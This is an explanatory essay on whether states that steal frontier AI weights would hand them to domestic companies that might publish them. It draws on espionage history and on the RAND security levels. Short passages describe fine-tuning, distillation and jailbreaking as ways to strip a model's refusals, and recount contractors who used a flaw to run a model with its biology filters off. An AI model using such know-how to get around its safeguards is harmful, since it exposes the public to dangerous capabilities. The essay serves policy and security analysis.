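# Would states pass stolen frontier AI weights to their own companies, and would those companies publish them?

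## What does a thief of model weights get, and why does it matter who receives them next?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn a request into an answer. During training, the developer's computers process huge quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions. This takes enormous computing power for a frontier model, which RAND, an American research institute, defined in its 2024 report on securing weights as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day. Copying the trained weights takes very little computing power because they are just a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model and alter it.

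That makes weights a target for espionage. An intelligence service that stole a frontier model could keep it for its own government or pass it to AI companies at home, one of which might publish a model built on it. Anyone could then download capabilities that the original developer had kept behind safeguards, meaning the training, filters and account controls that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. China comes up most often because it has both capable intelligence services and leading developers of downloadable models, but the reasoning applies to any state with both.

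### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send requests through a chat page or an API (the paid connection that lets other software use the model) and receive answers but not the weights. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download.

A thief who takes only a model's weights is in much the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model. The thief can run and modify the model but can't repeat the training that produced it, and doesn't get the next version when it comes out. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source" because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and code, without which nobody can rebuild the model from scratch (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

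How much this limits the thief depends on which model they took. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, argued that the most valuable targets are a laboratory's internal models, which are still in testing or used only by its own researchers. A model that can automate AI research or generate good training data could help a rival build its next generation. Unreleased models may also have abilities that no outsider has seen. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten current encryption. A stolen copy of a model that made such a discovery might well be able to repeat it.

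Openly released models have legitimate uses. ORF Middle East, a think tank, notes that a company can run an open model on its own machines, which keeps sensitive material in-house and costs a fraction as much as using a frontier model. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, used a Chinese open model for its own cyber defence for similar reasons. By July 2025 the site hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models, so a newly published model joins a large, active distribution system.

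The drawback is that nobody can take a release back, because people copy the file and pass it on, and the developer cannot reach the copies. Licences help only a little. For example, Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese developers used Meta's open models for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

### Which safeguards travel with the weights

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and that training changes the weights. On its servers, the developer also runs filters that read requests and replies and block some of them, limits what each account may do, and keeps logs that staff can check for signs of misuse. A thief who copies the weights gets the trained refusals but none of the protections on the servers. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report on the security of the laboratories, describes the danger that whoever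 stole the weights could run the model without some of its safety mechanisms and without any oversight from the company that made it.

An incident at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, shows that a model can run without its safety filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the code that unlocks the service, and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They had access to it for about two weeks, with no filter blocking dangerous requests about biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took the weights. If the contractors had copied them, Anthropic could not have cut off their access by cancelling a key.

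### Fine-tuning and distillation

The refusals that come with the weights are not hard to remove. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of its weights close to their original values. Companies routinely fine-tune models for harmless purposes, such as improving performance in a particular language or making the tone more suitable for customer service. The same procedure can teach a model to answer requests it used to refuse. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal, and also mention jailbreaking, in which a user gets past the refusals without changing the weights.

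They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's refusals through small, seemingly harmless changes that standard tests often failed to flag. A company that fine-tuned a model its government had stolen, only to give it a new name and manner, could also weaken its refusals unintentionally.

In distillation, a developer has one model, the teacher, produce many answers and trains another model, the student, to give similar ones. The student picks up much of the teacher's ability but has its own weights rather than a copy of the teacher's. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, calls the technique well established and often legitimate. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used it to pass the reasoning ability of its large R1 model to smaller models that cost less to run.

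A developer can distil a rival's closed model as a paying API customer if it can get around the rival's account controls. A company with stolen weights could instead run the model on its own machines, as often as its hardware allowed, with no filter and no account for the rival to close. The Cipher Brief described a "take and transfer" approach of this sort, in which Chinese developers would distil a stolen American model into smaller and cheaper ones. Here, a derivative model is any model that a company makes from another, whether by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

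### Who could steal frontier weights

RAND's 2024 report examined how to protect weights from a range of attackers. It argued that if AI systems became more capable quickly, laboratories would have to start investing in security at once. It set out five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker that a laboratory at that level could stop. The levels cover physical theft as well as hacking.

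*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, describes level 3 as a standard designed to disrupt crime syndicates and insider threats but not attackers with greater resources, such as states. Levels 4 and 5 are for state-backed attackers, with level 5 reserved for the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. An earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most laboratories at level 2 or 3 and suggested that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development.

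The Financial Times reported the newest assessment on December 4, 2026. Citing two people familiar with the matter, it said that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at level 3 or just below it. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, considers this well below what a laboratory needs against a state like China, according to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

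Anthropic disputes the characterisation, objecting that RAND carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This is a fair objection to the exact rating, since an outsider can easily miss a defence that the company keeps quiet about. It is a weaker objection to the overall picture, much of which Anthropic had already conceded. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could stop them. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, so the admission probably deserves more weight than the leaked rating.

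The gap is also unlikely to close quickly. Rosen's remedies include cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and letting fewer employees near sensitive material, all of which would slow model building. The Cipher Brief reported in 2025 that some experts thought the commercial security products then on sale could not protect any internet-connected system from an attack by a state.

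### The public record

As of early December 2026, the press appears not to have reported any state stealing a frontier model's weights, and weak defences don't show that anyone has breached them.

None of the incidents made public so far was a theft of model weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of how its systems were designed. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview used the model but did not take its weights. The American accusations of 2026 against Chinese AI companies concern distillation, which collects a model's answers rather than its weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused China-based companies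 of distilling American frontier models, and eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at six.

The lack of public reports of such a theft is some evidence, though not strong, that none has happened. Several embarrassing lapses at AI companies have become public, some of them much less serious than the loss of a frontier model. But an intelligence service that had succeeded would want to hide it, if only so that it could come back for the next model. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the laboratory might not notice, and if it did, it could have commercial or legal reasons to keep quiet.

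### The people who can steal weights and the people who would misuse them

If the RAND scale is roughly right, only a few states, and perhaps an unusually well-placed insider, could steal frontier weights from a well-run laboratory. These states might do a good deal of harm with a stolen model. The Cipher Brief predicted that China would use one for military purposes and to hack American infrastructure.

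States have reasons to avoid helping terrorists kill large numbers of people. An epidemic would expose the state's own population, and other governments might retaliate against whoever supplied the means. A state that wants weapons of mass destruction can develop them under its own control, and it gains nothing when a cult or a lone extremist acquires the same ability.

The people who might actually attempt such an attack are mostly in the opposite position. They are small groups and individuals, usually with less money and less technical skill than the crime syndicates that level 3 can keep out. They could use a dangerous model if they had one, but they have no realistic way of taking it from the laboratory. (How much it would help them is a separate and disputed question.)

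A thief might not sell them access either. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that attackers wouldn't make money by offering a stolen model to the public through an API. Banerjee's example is Russia, which lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allows a possible exception for a model that wasn't already on the market and performs unusually well for its price. Some of the unreleased models that a spy would most want might fit that description.

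A state's theft of a frontier model does not by itself put the model in the hands of people who want to cause mass harm, but a domestic company's release of it would. The company wouldn't have to intend any harm, since open-weight developers normally publish strong models to win users and attention. A state with good hackers but no such companies could steal a model, but nobody at home would be likely to publish it. This is why China's companies matter as well as its spies. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models, and that researchers see this as narrowing its gap with the United States.

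### Four links

The route from the laboratory to the public has four links:

1. **Theft.** A state service copies the weights of a frontier model, in a form that it can actually run.
2. **Transfer.** The service, or the government above it, gives the weights to at least one domestic AI company, or lets the company use them.
3. **Derivative model.** The company makes a model of its own from the stolen one, by fine-tuning, distillation or some other method, and the result keeps a good part of the original's capability.
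4. **Public release.** The company publishes the weights of that model for anyone to download.

Theft, transfer and publication are each conditional on the step before. Whether an intelligence service would share weights it had stolen may depend on why it stole them. A service that wanted a model for its own hacking operations has different reasons to share it than one ordered to help national industry. Chinese companies often publish models they trained themselves, but this is only a partial guide to whether they would publish a model they knew came from a stolen one, because they would then have other concerns.

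If the route stops at theft, the state keeps the stolen model for its own use. If a company builds a derivative model and sells access through an API, the public can use it, but the company can still filter requests and close accounts. The company permanently loses that control only if the weights are published.

Dangerous capabilities can also reach the public in ways that skip part of this sequence. An employee of the laboratory, or of the company that received the stolen weights, could post the weights online without any company deciding to publish them. A corrupt officer could sell the weights to a criminal group. A company could distil a closed model through its API and publish the student model without anyone stealing weights. Leaks and sales depend on the discipline of individuals and on what a buyer would pay, whereas the four links depend on the interests of a government and its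 leading AI companies.

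## Have intelligence services passed stolen technology to companies before?

Transfer has by far the longest record of the four links. Intelligence services in several countries have stolen industrial technology and given it to factories that had asked for it. The best evidence comes from the Soviet Union and East Germany, because outsiders obtained the services' own files. The evidence on China consists mostly of American indictments, and few of the people charged have stood trial.

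### The Soviet request system

In the Soviet Union, engineering design bureaus in twelve defence industries began the process by requesting Western machines or documents from the Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK, which included the ministers for aircraft, missiles, electronics and other arms industries. The VPK compiled the requests it approved into a list. An entry might give the ministry that wanted the item, the item's priority, the maximum price the state would pay and the agencies assigned to obtain it. The KGB and the military intelligence service, the GRU, did most of the collecting, with help from allied services in Eastern Europe. A state committee for science and technology processed much of the material and tracked how the industries used it. Every year the ministries evaluated what they had received, and the VPK compiled the results for the Communist Party leadership.

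This account comes from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which relied heavily on the Soviets' own figures. The report does not name the organisation that prepared it. In *LETTER TO (SANITIZED) FROM ROBERT M. GATES*, Gates, who was then in charge of analysis at the CIA, told a correspondent that the report's graphics and style might look familiar, a fairly clear hint that the CIA had prepared it.

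The lists could be specific. In the mid-1970s, the Ministry of the Radio Industry requested technical documents on three models of the IBM 370 computer, with operating system data no older than 1974, and the VPK gave the job to the KGB. The Soviet Ryad computers were copied from the IBM design. Another ministry asked for an American machine that tested memory chips. The collectors obtained one, and Soviet engineers copied its design, which saved several hundred man-years of work.

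The KGB did this work through Directorate T, which the Soviet leadership set up in 1970, and its officers abroad, known as Line X. *The Farewell Dossier*, a memoir by Weiss, an economist who served on the National Security Council staff, describes how Line X placed its own people in Soviet trade and scientific delegations. About a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. On a visit to Boeing, a Soviet guest put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

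In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and collectors fully or partly met about a third of them. According to the 1985 report, the material helped more than 5,000 military research projects a year. Most of these projects reached a higher technical standard as a result. More than a thousand skipped or shortened a stage of research, several hundred were new projects, and about a hundred changed their technical approach. The Soviet aviation and radar industries estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved them about five years.

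Weiss writes that Line X met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests, a much higher success rate. The two figures may be compatible, since the VPK kept unmet requests on its list, and a service that fills a third of them each year could eventually fill most of them. Both should be read with some caution, because Soviet managers tended to exaggerate the savings they reported and the American officials who published the figures wanted tighter export controls. The 1985 report acknowledges the exaggeration but still judges the totals conservative. It is probably more informative that only about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents went into military research projects.

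The recipients were ministries and state factories. Unlike modern companies, they didn't compete for customers abroad or worry much about lawsuits. Like companies, they had engineers who knew what they lacked and a channel for asking the intelligence services to get it.

Even with this channel, the Soviet Union didn't catch up in computing. The Office of the Secretary of Defense said the Soviet weakness was in engineering advanced devices for mass production. Soviet engineers had copied Intel's 8080A processor so closely that they reused part of its product number. To copy more complex chips, they would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how these fitted together and master the manufacturing steps. According to Weiss, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser later admitted that the country had trailed the West by 15 years in computers and microelectronics. Still, the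 gap might have been wider without the theft.

### The Farewell dossier

Western governments learned how the system worked from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whose job was to evaluate what Directorate T collected. He volunteered his services to French intelligence, which codenamed him Farewell, and photographed about 4,000 KGB documents. The documents included lists of the organisations involved, summaries of what each had achieved and still wanted, and the names of more than 200 Line X officers. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov in July 1981.

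The documents gave the CIA the Soviet shopping list. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to the CIA's director, William Casey, that the agency supply some of the items itself, after altering them so that they would look genuine on arrival and fail later. The CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI then did so, with help from American companies. By Weiss's account, doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss thought the plan would work even if the KGB found out, because the Soviets would then distrust everything that Line X had collected. (A company that received stolen model weights would have some reason for the same suspicion.)

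In a more dramatic and widely repeated version of the story, the CIA's computer sabotage caused a huge explosion in Siberia. The American journalist William Safire, a former colleague of Weiss, told it in a 2004 column carried by the Taipei Times (2004). Thomas Reed, another former official, wrote in a memoir the same year that doctored control software had blown up a gas pipeline in 1982. A retired KGB officer from the region denied this and attributed the blast he remembered to poor construction. Weiss helped devise the operation and had good reason to publicise its successes, yet he mentions the faulty turbines and no explosion. The explosion is best treated as unproven, but there is much better evidence for the broader programme of altered goods.

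In the same period, NATO governments used Vetrov's list of names to expel or expose about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. The leak came from Vetrov, whose job in the evaluation office let him see what every part of the system was collecting, and not from any of the factories.

### East German industry and the Stasi

East Germany is the only case in which anyone has measured how much a whole economy gained from stolen technology. Its security ministry, the Stasi, ran a department for scientific and technical espionage with about 260 full-time staff by 1988. Informants in West German companies, mostly engineers and other mid-level salaried employees, supplied the department with information.

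East German firms placed orders with the Stasi, much as the Soviet ministries did with their intelligence services. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip, then at the industry's leading edge. Stasi records show several deliveries in response to his request in 1988, from sources with codenames such as "Joker" and "Zelter". The relationship became so close that the Stasi set up a branch office inside Zeiss. The company presented a working one-megabit chip in September 1988, but East Germany never managed to mass-produce it.

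The Stasi took care to hide the source of its material from the state firms and institutes that received it. Informants gave items to their handlers, and a separate evaluation department registered each one under the source's number and codename, described it with keywords and forwarded it to the firms and institutes that might use it. Historians describe the department's staff as "neutralising" documents before a factory saw them, by removing marks that could identify the original owner or the informant. An engineer at Zeiss could guess that a drawing came from the West but had little chance of working out who had taken it. Hiding the source of an AI model may be harder than hiding the source of a drawing.

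The registration database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. It holds 189,725 items from 2,968 informants, nearly all from 1970 to 1989. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to estimate what the spying was worth. They took the 2,000 most common keywords, matched those they could to 16 industrial sectors, and counted how much information each sector received. They combined these counts with estimates of each sector's total factor productivity (TFP), the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

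Their main equation asks whether the gap between West and East German productivity narrowed faster in sectors that had recently received more stolen information. In simplified form it is

Δ log(TFP West / TFP East) = ρ × (items received / sector output) + controls

The regression relates the change in the gap over the next three years to the items that arrived in the previous three. It controls for the difference in patent applications and the initial size of the gap, and includes fixed effects for each sector and year. In the preferred version, the coefficient on the flow of items, ρ, is −0.049, so more information was associated with a shrinking gap. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow, about 1.4 items per million euros of output, narrowed the gap by about 6.9 percentage points.

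The Stasi may have concentrated on sectors that were going to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson tried to account for this in two ways. They first used only the flow of information predicted from informants already in place in 1970, before the Stasi could have known which sectors would do well later. They then used cases in which a productive informant stopped reporting, often perhaps because of retirement or a lost job. Both methods gave a larger effect than the original estimate. They also looked for the same pattern between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the Stasi's material, and found none overall.

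Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity was about 35 percent of the West German level, as the study's 2017 draft implies, it would have been about 30 percent without the spying. Both versions found that spying raised East Germany's relative productivity, but the draft's simulation put the effect at less than half the later estimate, so its exact size evidently depends a good deal on modelling choices.

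Most of the measured benefit came from the under 3 percent of graded items that Stasi evaluators had rated "very valuable". Items with low ratings also appeared to help somewhat, which suggests that the grades were a rough guide. The gains were largest where East Germany was already fairly close to the West, presumably because its engineers could understand and apply what they received. Electronics was the Stasi's favourite target, but the productivity gap in that sector still widened, from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimated in the draft that it would have reached 562 percent without espionage.

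Stolen information also displaced domestic research. East German sectors that received more of it applied for fewer patents in the following years, while West German patenting did not change. The saving was welcome at the time, but a firm that stops doing its own research becomes more dependent on stolen information.

According to Georgia Tech, the historian Kristie Macrakis, who spent more than a decade on the Stasi's databases, considers the programme ultimately a failure. She argues that the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that science needs. Her conclusion need not contradict the economists', since East Germany could have gained from each delivery and still fallen further behind in the industry it cared most about. She also points out that nobody has traced how individual firms absorbed the stolen technology. Such research would provide the most useful evidence for predicting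 what an AI company might do.

The Barcelona School of Economics' summary *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists reasons for caution in applying the result today: East Germany had a planned economy, was under a trade embargo and used older spying methods. The summary suggests that the findings may still apply to countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia.

### The Chinese cases

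Nobody has published an equivalent archive for China, so the evidence comes from a series of American prosecutions, which usually document the theft better than the handover to companies.

In May 2014 the Justice Department unsealed charges against five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the Chinese army. The indictment named five companies and a trade union as victims, including the nuclear company Westinghouse, US Steel and the solar manufacturer SolarWorld. One officer allegedly stole Westinghouse's pipe designs in 2010, while the company was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company over building reactors. Another allegedly took SolarWorld's production cost data and its lawyers' correspondence during a trade dispute with Chinese manufacturers. Much of the stolen material was therefore commercial information, which is useful in a negotiation but not for learning how to build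 a product.

Prosecutors mostly relied on the timing and on which Chinese firms had an interest in the files to infer who benefited. But they alleged a more direct link in one case, saying in the indictment that a state-owned steel company hired the same army hacking unit between 2006 and at least 2009. The unit allegedly assigned one of the accused officers to build the company a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries, including American companies. The Chinese government called the charges fabricated. No court has tested the allegation, because American police have not been able to arrest any of the five officers.

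In the jet engine case, Xu Yanjun, an officer in the Jiangsu provincial branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, approached aviation engineers under a false name and invited them to China to give paid talks. One worked for GE Aviation, whose composite fan blades and casings were the target. GE and the FBI found out, took over the correspondence and lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018. A jury in Ohio convicted him in 2021 of conspiring to steal trade secrets for the benefit of the Chinese state, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison the following year. The case is unusual because a serving Chinese intelligence officer stood trial before a jury.

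A separate indictment in 2018 accused other Jiangsu officers and hackers working for them of breaking into aerospace companies between 2010 and 2015 to get data on an engine that GE and the French company Safran were developing for airliners. Two employees at Safran's Suzhou office allegedly helped, one of them by planting malware on a company computer. A Chinese state-owned company was working on a comparable engine at the time, and the security firm CrowdStrike argued in 2019 that the stolen data had probably shortened that engine's development by years. That is plausible, but the result so far resembles the Soviet experience. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with the Western engine because the Chinese one was not ready.

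In the only one of these cases that concerns AI, nobody proved that an intelligence service was involved. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer charged in 2024, took thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train large models. Business Today (2026) reports that in 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models. It also reports that documents pointed to plans to replicate and upgrade Google's platform for Chinese needs. Ding had also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme.

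A jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as being for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. The evidence showed that Ding took the material but not that he knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In his ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as reported in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

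The government's failure is more telling because it did not have to prove that a state had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Ding had argued before the trial that the espionage charge could not apply because no government had done so. Chhabria rejected this because the statute contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reports. Prosecutors had to prove only what Ding knew or intended, and they did not convince the judge.

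Ding was sentenced in September to one year less a day and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which comprised five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing against the remaining convictions. The case shows that an insider with commercial ambitions can carry AI secrets towards a Chinese start-up without any spy arranging it, but it is weak evidence about what the Ministry of State Security would do with secrets it obtained itself.

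### The 2015 commitment

The American government has long distinguished spying for the state from spying for companies, and in September 2015 it persuaded China to accept a version of that distinction. Presidents Obama and Xi each promised that their governments would not conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give their companies a competitive advantage. The G20 countries endorsed the same principle two months later.

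The promise did not cover secrets stolen by a recruited employee, or hacking for military or political purposes. A service that hacked a laboratory would have broken it if the purpose was to help a domestic AI company compete, but not if the purpose was to study the laboratory's model for defence.

The promise may have reduced hacking less than it first seemed to. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, and China was reorganising its army at the time. Much of the hacking later appeared to move from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were harder to catch, so some of the fall in detected break-ins may have been due to better concealment.

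By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking its 2015 promise. That December the Justice Department charged two hackers, alleging that they worked with the ministry's Tianjin bureau and had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which gave them access to clients in many countries. Britain also accused China of violating the commitment. China denied the charges, as it had in 2014. At most, the promise may have made theft for companies more discreet and somewhat rarer for a year or two.

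The United States says its intelligence services do not steal for companies. A presidential directive of January 2014 allows them to collect foreign trade secrets for national security but forbids doing so to give American firms a commercial advantage. They do spy on foreign companies. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed the NSA targeting the Brazilian oil company Petrobras and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. In 2000 James Woolsey, a former CIA director, wrote that the United States had spied on European firms to catch them paying bribes, and had then complained to the governments concerned instead of telling American competitors.

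None of the Snowden documents is publicly known to show an agency handing a stolen design to an American company. This gives some support to the official position, though a leak from one agency can't show what every agency does. Not all American allies have followed the same policy. Pierre Marion, who ran the French foreign intelligence service in the early 1980s, later acknowledged setting up a branch to collect the secrets of foreign companies, including American ones.

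### Why the known cases overstate sharing

These cases don't establish that services usually share what they steal, because sharing makes a theft easier to discover. It involves engineers, managers and sometimes a visible product, any of which can reveal the theft. Far fewer people see material that stays inside a service.

Known cases can greatly overstate how often intelligence services share stolen technology with companies. Suppose, for example, that services carry out 1,000 thefts and share the results of 100. If one in ten of the shared thefts comes to light but only one in a hundred of the others, the public will learn of ten shared thefts and nine others. More than half of the known cases would then involve sharing, compared with a tenth of all thefts.

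The theft of personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management, which came to light in 2015, is probably a case of an intelligence service keeping what it stole. American officials attributed the theft to China. The files covered more than 21 million people and would have been valuable to criminals, but they do not appear to have turned up for sale. The public knows of the theft only because the victim noticed it. The comparison with model weights is loose, because these were personal records and not technology.

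The Soviet and East German files partly avoid this problem because they list what the services collected, whether or not anyone outside had noticed. Almost none of this material would be public without Vetrov and a lucky accident in Berlin. But the files come from departments whose purpose was to supply industry, so they can show how well a government shares secrets once it has decided to, but not how often an intelligence service with a valuable secret decides to share it.

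There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because American investigators can't follow a handover inside China. Some thefts that look like ordinary spying may have ended with a company getting the technology. Recipients are also hard to bring to court. The law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* recounts how the state-owned Pangang companies, accused of obtaining an American process for making white pigment, spent years disputing whether prosecutors had properly served them with a summons. The government eventually dropped the case. The first bias is probably larger among publicly known cases, but nobody has the data to measure either.

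### What the recipients did with the material

How well recipients could use stolen designs depended heavily on what they already knew. Soviet factories struggled to manufacture what their designers had copied, Zeiss could make a sample chip but could not mass-produce it, and the Chinese engine was late. The Stasi study found the same pattern across a whole economy: the sectors that were least behind gained the most.

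This is only partly reassuring about AI. Weights are more like a finished product than like a blueprint, which someone still has to turn into a product. The leading Chinese developers are also much closer to the frontier than East Germany's chip makers were to theirs. Judging by the Stasi evidence, that would make them better than average at using what they received.

No factory or company in these cases published the designs that an intelligence service had given it. Publication would have removed any advantage the designs gave and shown the victim exactly what had been stolen. Soviet industry did put copied chips into products, and Western analysts who took them apart could recognise their origin, but this revealed far less than publishing the plans would have.

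These firms also had no commercial reason to give designs away, while an open-weight developer gains users by giving its models away. The firms' failure to publish is therefore weaker evidence about AI companies than it might seem.

The closest thing to a threat of publication came from hackers, not from a company that received stolen technology. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi with stealing from companies around the world, partly for China's Ministry of State Security and partly for their own profit. According to the indictment, they demanded cryptocurrency from at least one victim and threatened to post its stolen source code online if it refused to pay.

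## Would a state give stolen weights to its AI companies or keep them?

The Soviet and East German intelligence services passed what they stole to industry because that was their job. A service that stole a model from an AI laboratory might want to use it in its own operations, and would probably want to steal the next one too. Its main reason not to share the model is that sharing might reveal the theft. The service could then lose its access and sources, and its government could lose standing.

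### Four choices

The simplest choice is for the service to keep the weights to itself. It could use the model to find software flaws, write attack tools and sort through intercepted messages. It would also learn what the rival's best system can do, which would help with defence. A few racks of AI servers can hold even a very large model, so a big service could run one without a company's help. Perhaps ten or twenty people would have to know where the model came from. But the service would probably lack the staff to improve the model, and its copy would fall behind as the laboratories built better models.

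If the service shared the weights with the army or a closed state research programme, the state could also use the model for military planning and weapons research, and perhaps to help build a model of its own. Everyone involved would have a security clearance, and outsiders would have no product to examine. A hundred or more people across several agencies could still know about the weights.

A trusted company could do more with the weights, because it employs people who train such models and has the computing power to do it. Its managers could tell a small team the truth and let everyone else believe the model was developed in-house. The secret would get harder to keep as the project grew, since engineers know roughly what their company has trained and on how many chips. Several hundred people might end up knowing or strongly suspecting that the weights were stolen.

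Sharing the weights across the industry would bring the largest economic gain and keep the state from depending on one firm, but the state would come close to giving up on secrecy. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. Thousands of people could learn the secret, and because these companies compete for the same engineers, some would soon move elsewhere.

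A state could also keep stolen weights at first and give them to a company later. Its intelligence service might keep a model while it is the best available, then hand it over a year later, when the service has stolen a better one and has less reason to protect the first.

### Reasons to share

A state has reason to share stolen weights with its companies because they have engineers and computing power that intelligence services mostly lack. The case for sharing also depends on what the state wants from AI. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a commission of the US Congress that stealing AI technology would strengthen Chinese industry and weaken American companies' markets and influence. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable system, while China is trying to reach the most users with free models that are good enough for many jobs. Keeping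 a stolen model inside an intelligence service would not help China reach those users.

Stolen models also go out of date quickly. A copied radar design could be useful to Soviet industry for years, but a frontier model may lose its lead within months. An intelligence service that keeps its copy secret for two years could be protecting a model that its own country's companies have already surpassed.

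On the other hand, Chinese companies can already gain a lot from American models without the state's help. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse them of distilling American models, "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". If the accusation is right, companies have less need of stolen weights for models that are on sale. Spies could help them most by stealing a model that isn't available to customers, but an intelligence service would also most want to hide that kind of theft.

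### Reasons to keep the weights

If the laboratory learned of the theft, it would close the route the thieves had used, look for the insider who helped them and tighten its security. The intelligence service would lose its chance to steal the next few models, each probably better than the one it had, and its source might go to prison. For a service that plans years ahead, losing those models could easily outweigh what a company would gain from the current one.

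Sanctions would fall mostly on the company. The United States sanctioned five Chinese entities in the Linwei Ding case even after a judge had thrown out the espionage convictions. A leading developer caught with a stolen frontier model would probably face worse, and it could lose foreign customers. The diplomatic damage is harder to judge. Earlier accusations led to denials and few trials, so Chinese leaders may not expect another one to do much harm. Breaking China's 2015 promise not to steal secrets for its companies would probably add little to the damage. Lohn remembers optimism about such restraint at the time but hears less of it today.

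The value of secrecy also depends on whether the victim already knows about the theft. If the laboratory has detected it and its government has publicly blamed the culprit, the intelligence service has already lost most of its access and has less reason to keep the weights from companies. Better detection at the laboratories might therefore make some stolen weights more likely to reach companies, although it should also deter some thefts and interrupt others. The recipient would still face the threat of sanctions, which is an argument for governments to make that threat clear in advance.

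### China's mixed incentives

Lohn, who leads a small team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, testified on April 30, 2026 that China's incentives to steal American AI were mixed. He said those incentives had been limited until recently, but the best models were starting to give an advantage in hacking.

He singled out Mythos, an Anthropic model that had alarmed security experts and was not on general sale. China could try ordinary commercial models, but it would have to steal Mythos to find out what the model could do. The companies building such systems also had lists of thousands of newly found, unfixed software flaws, which a spy might want as much as the model.

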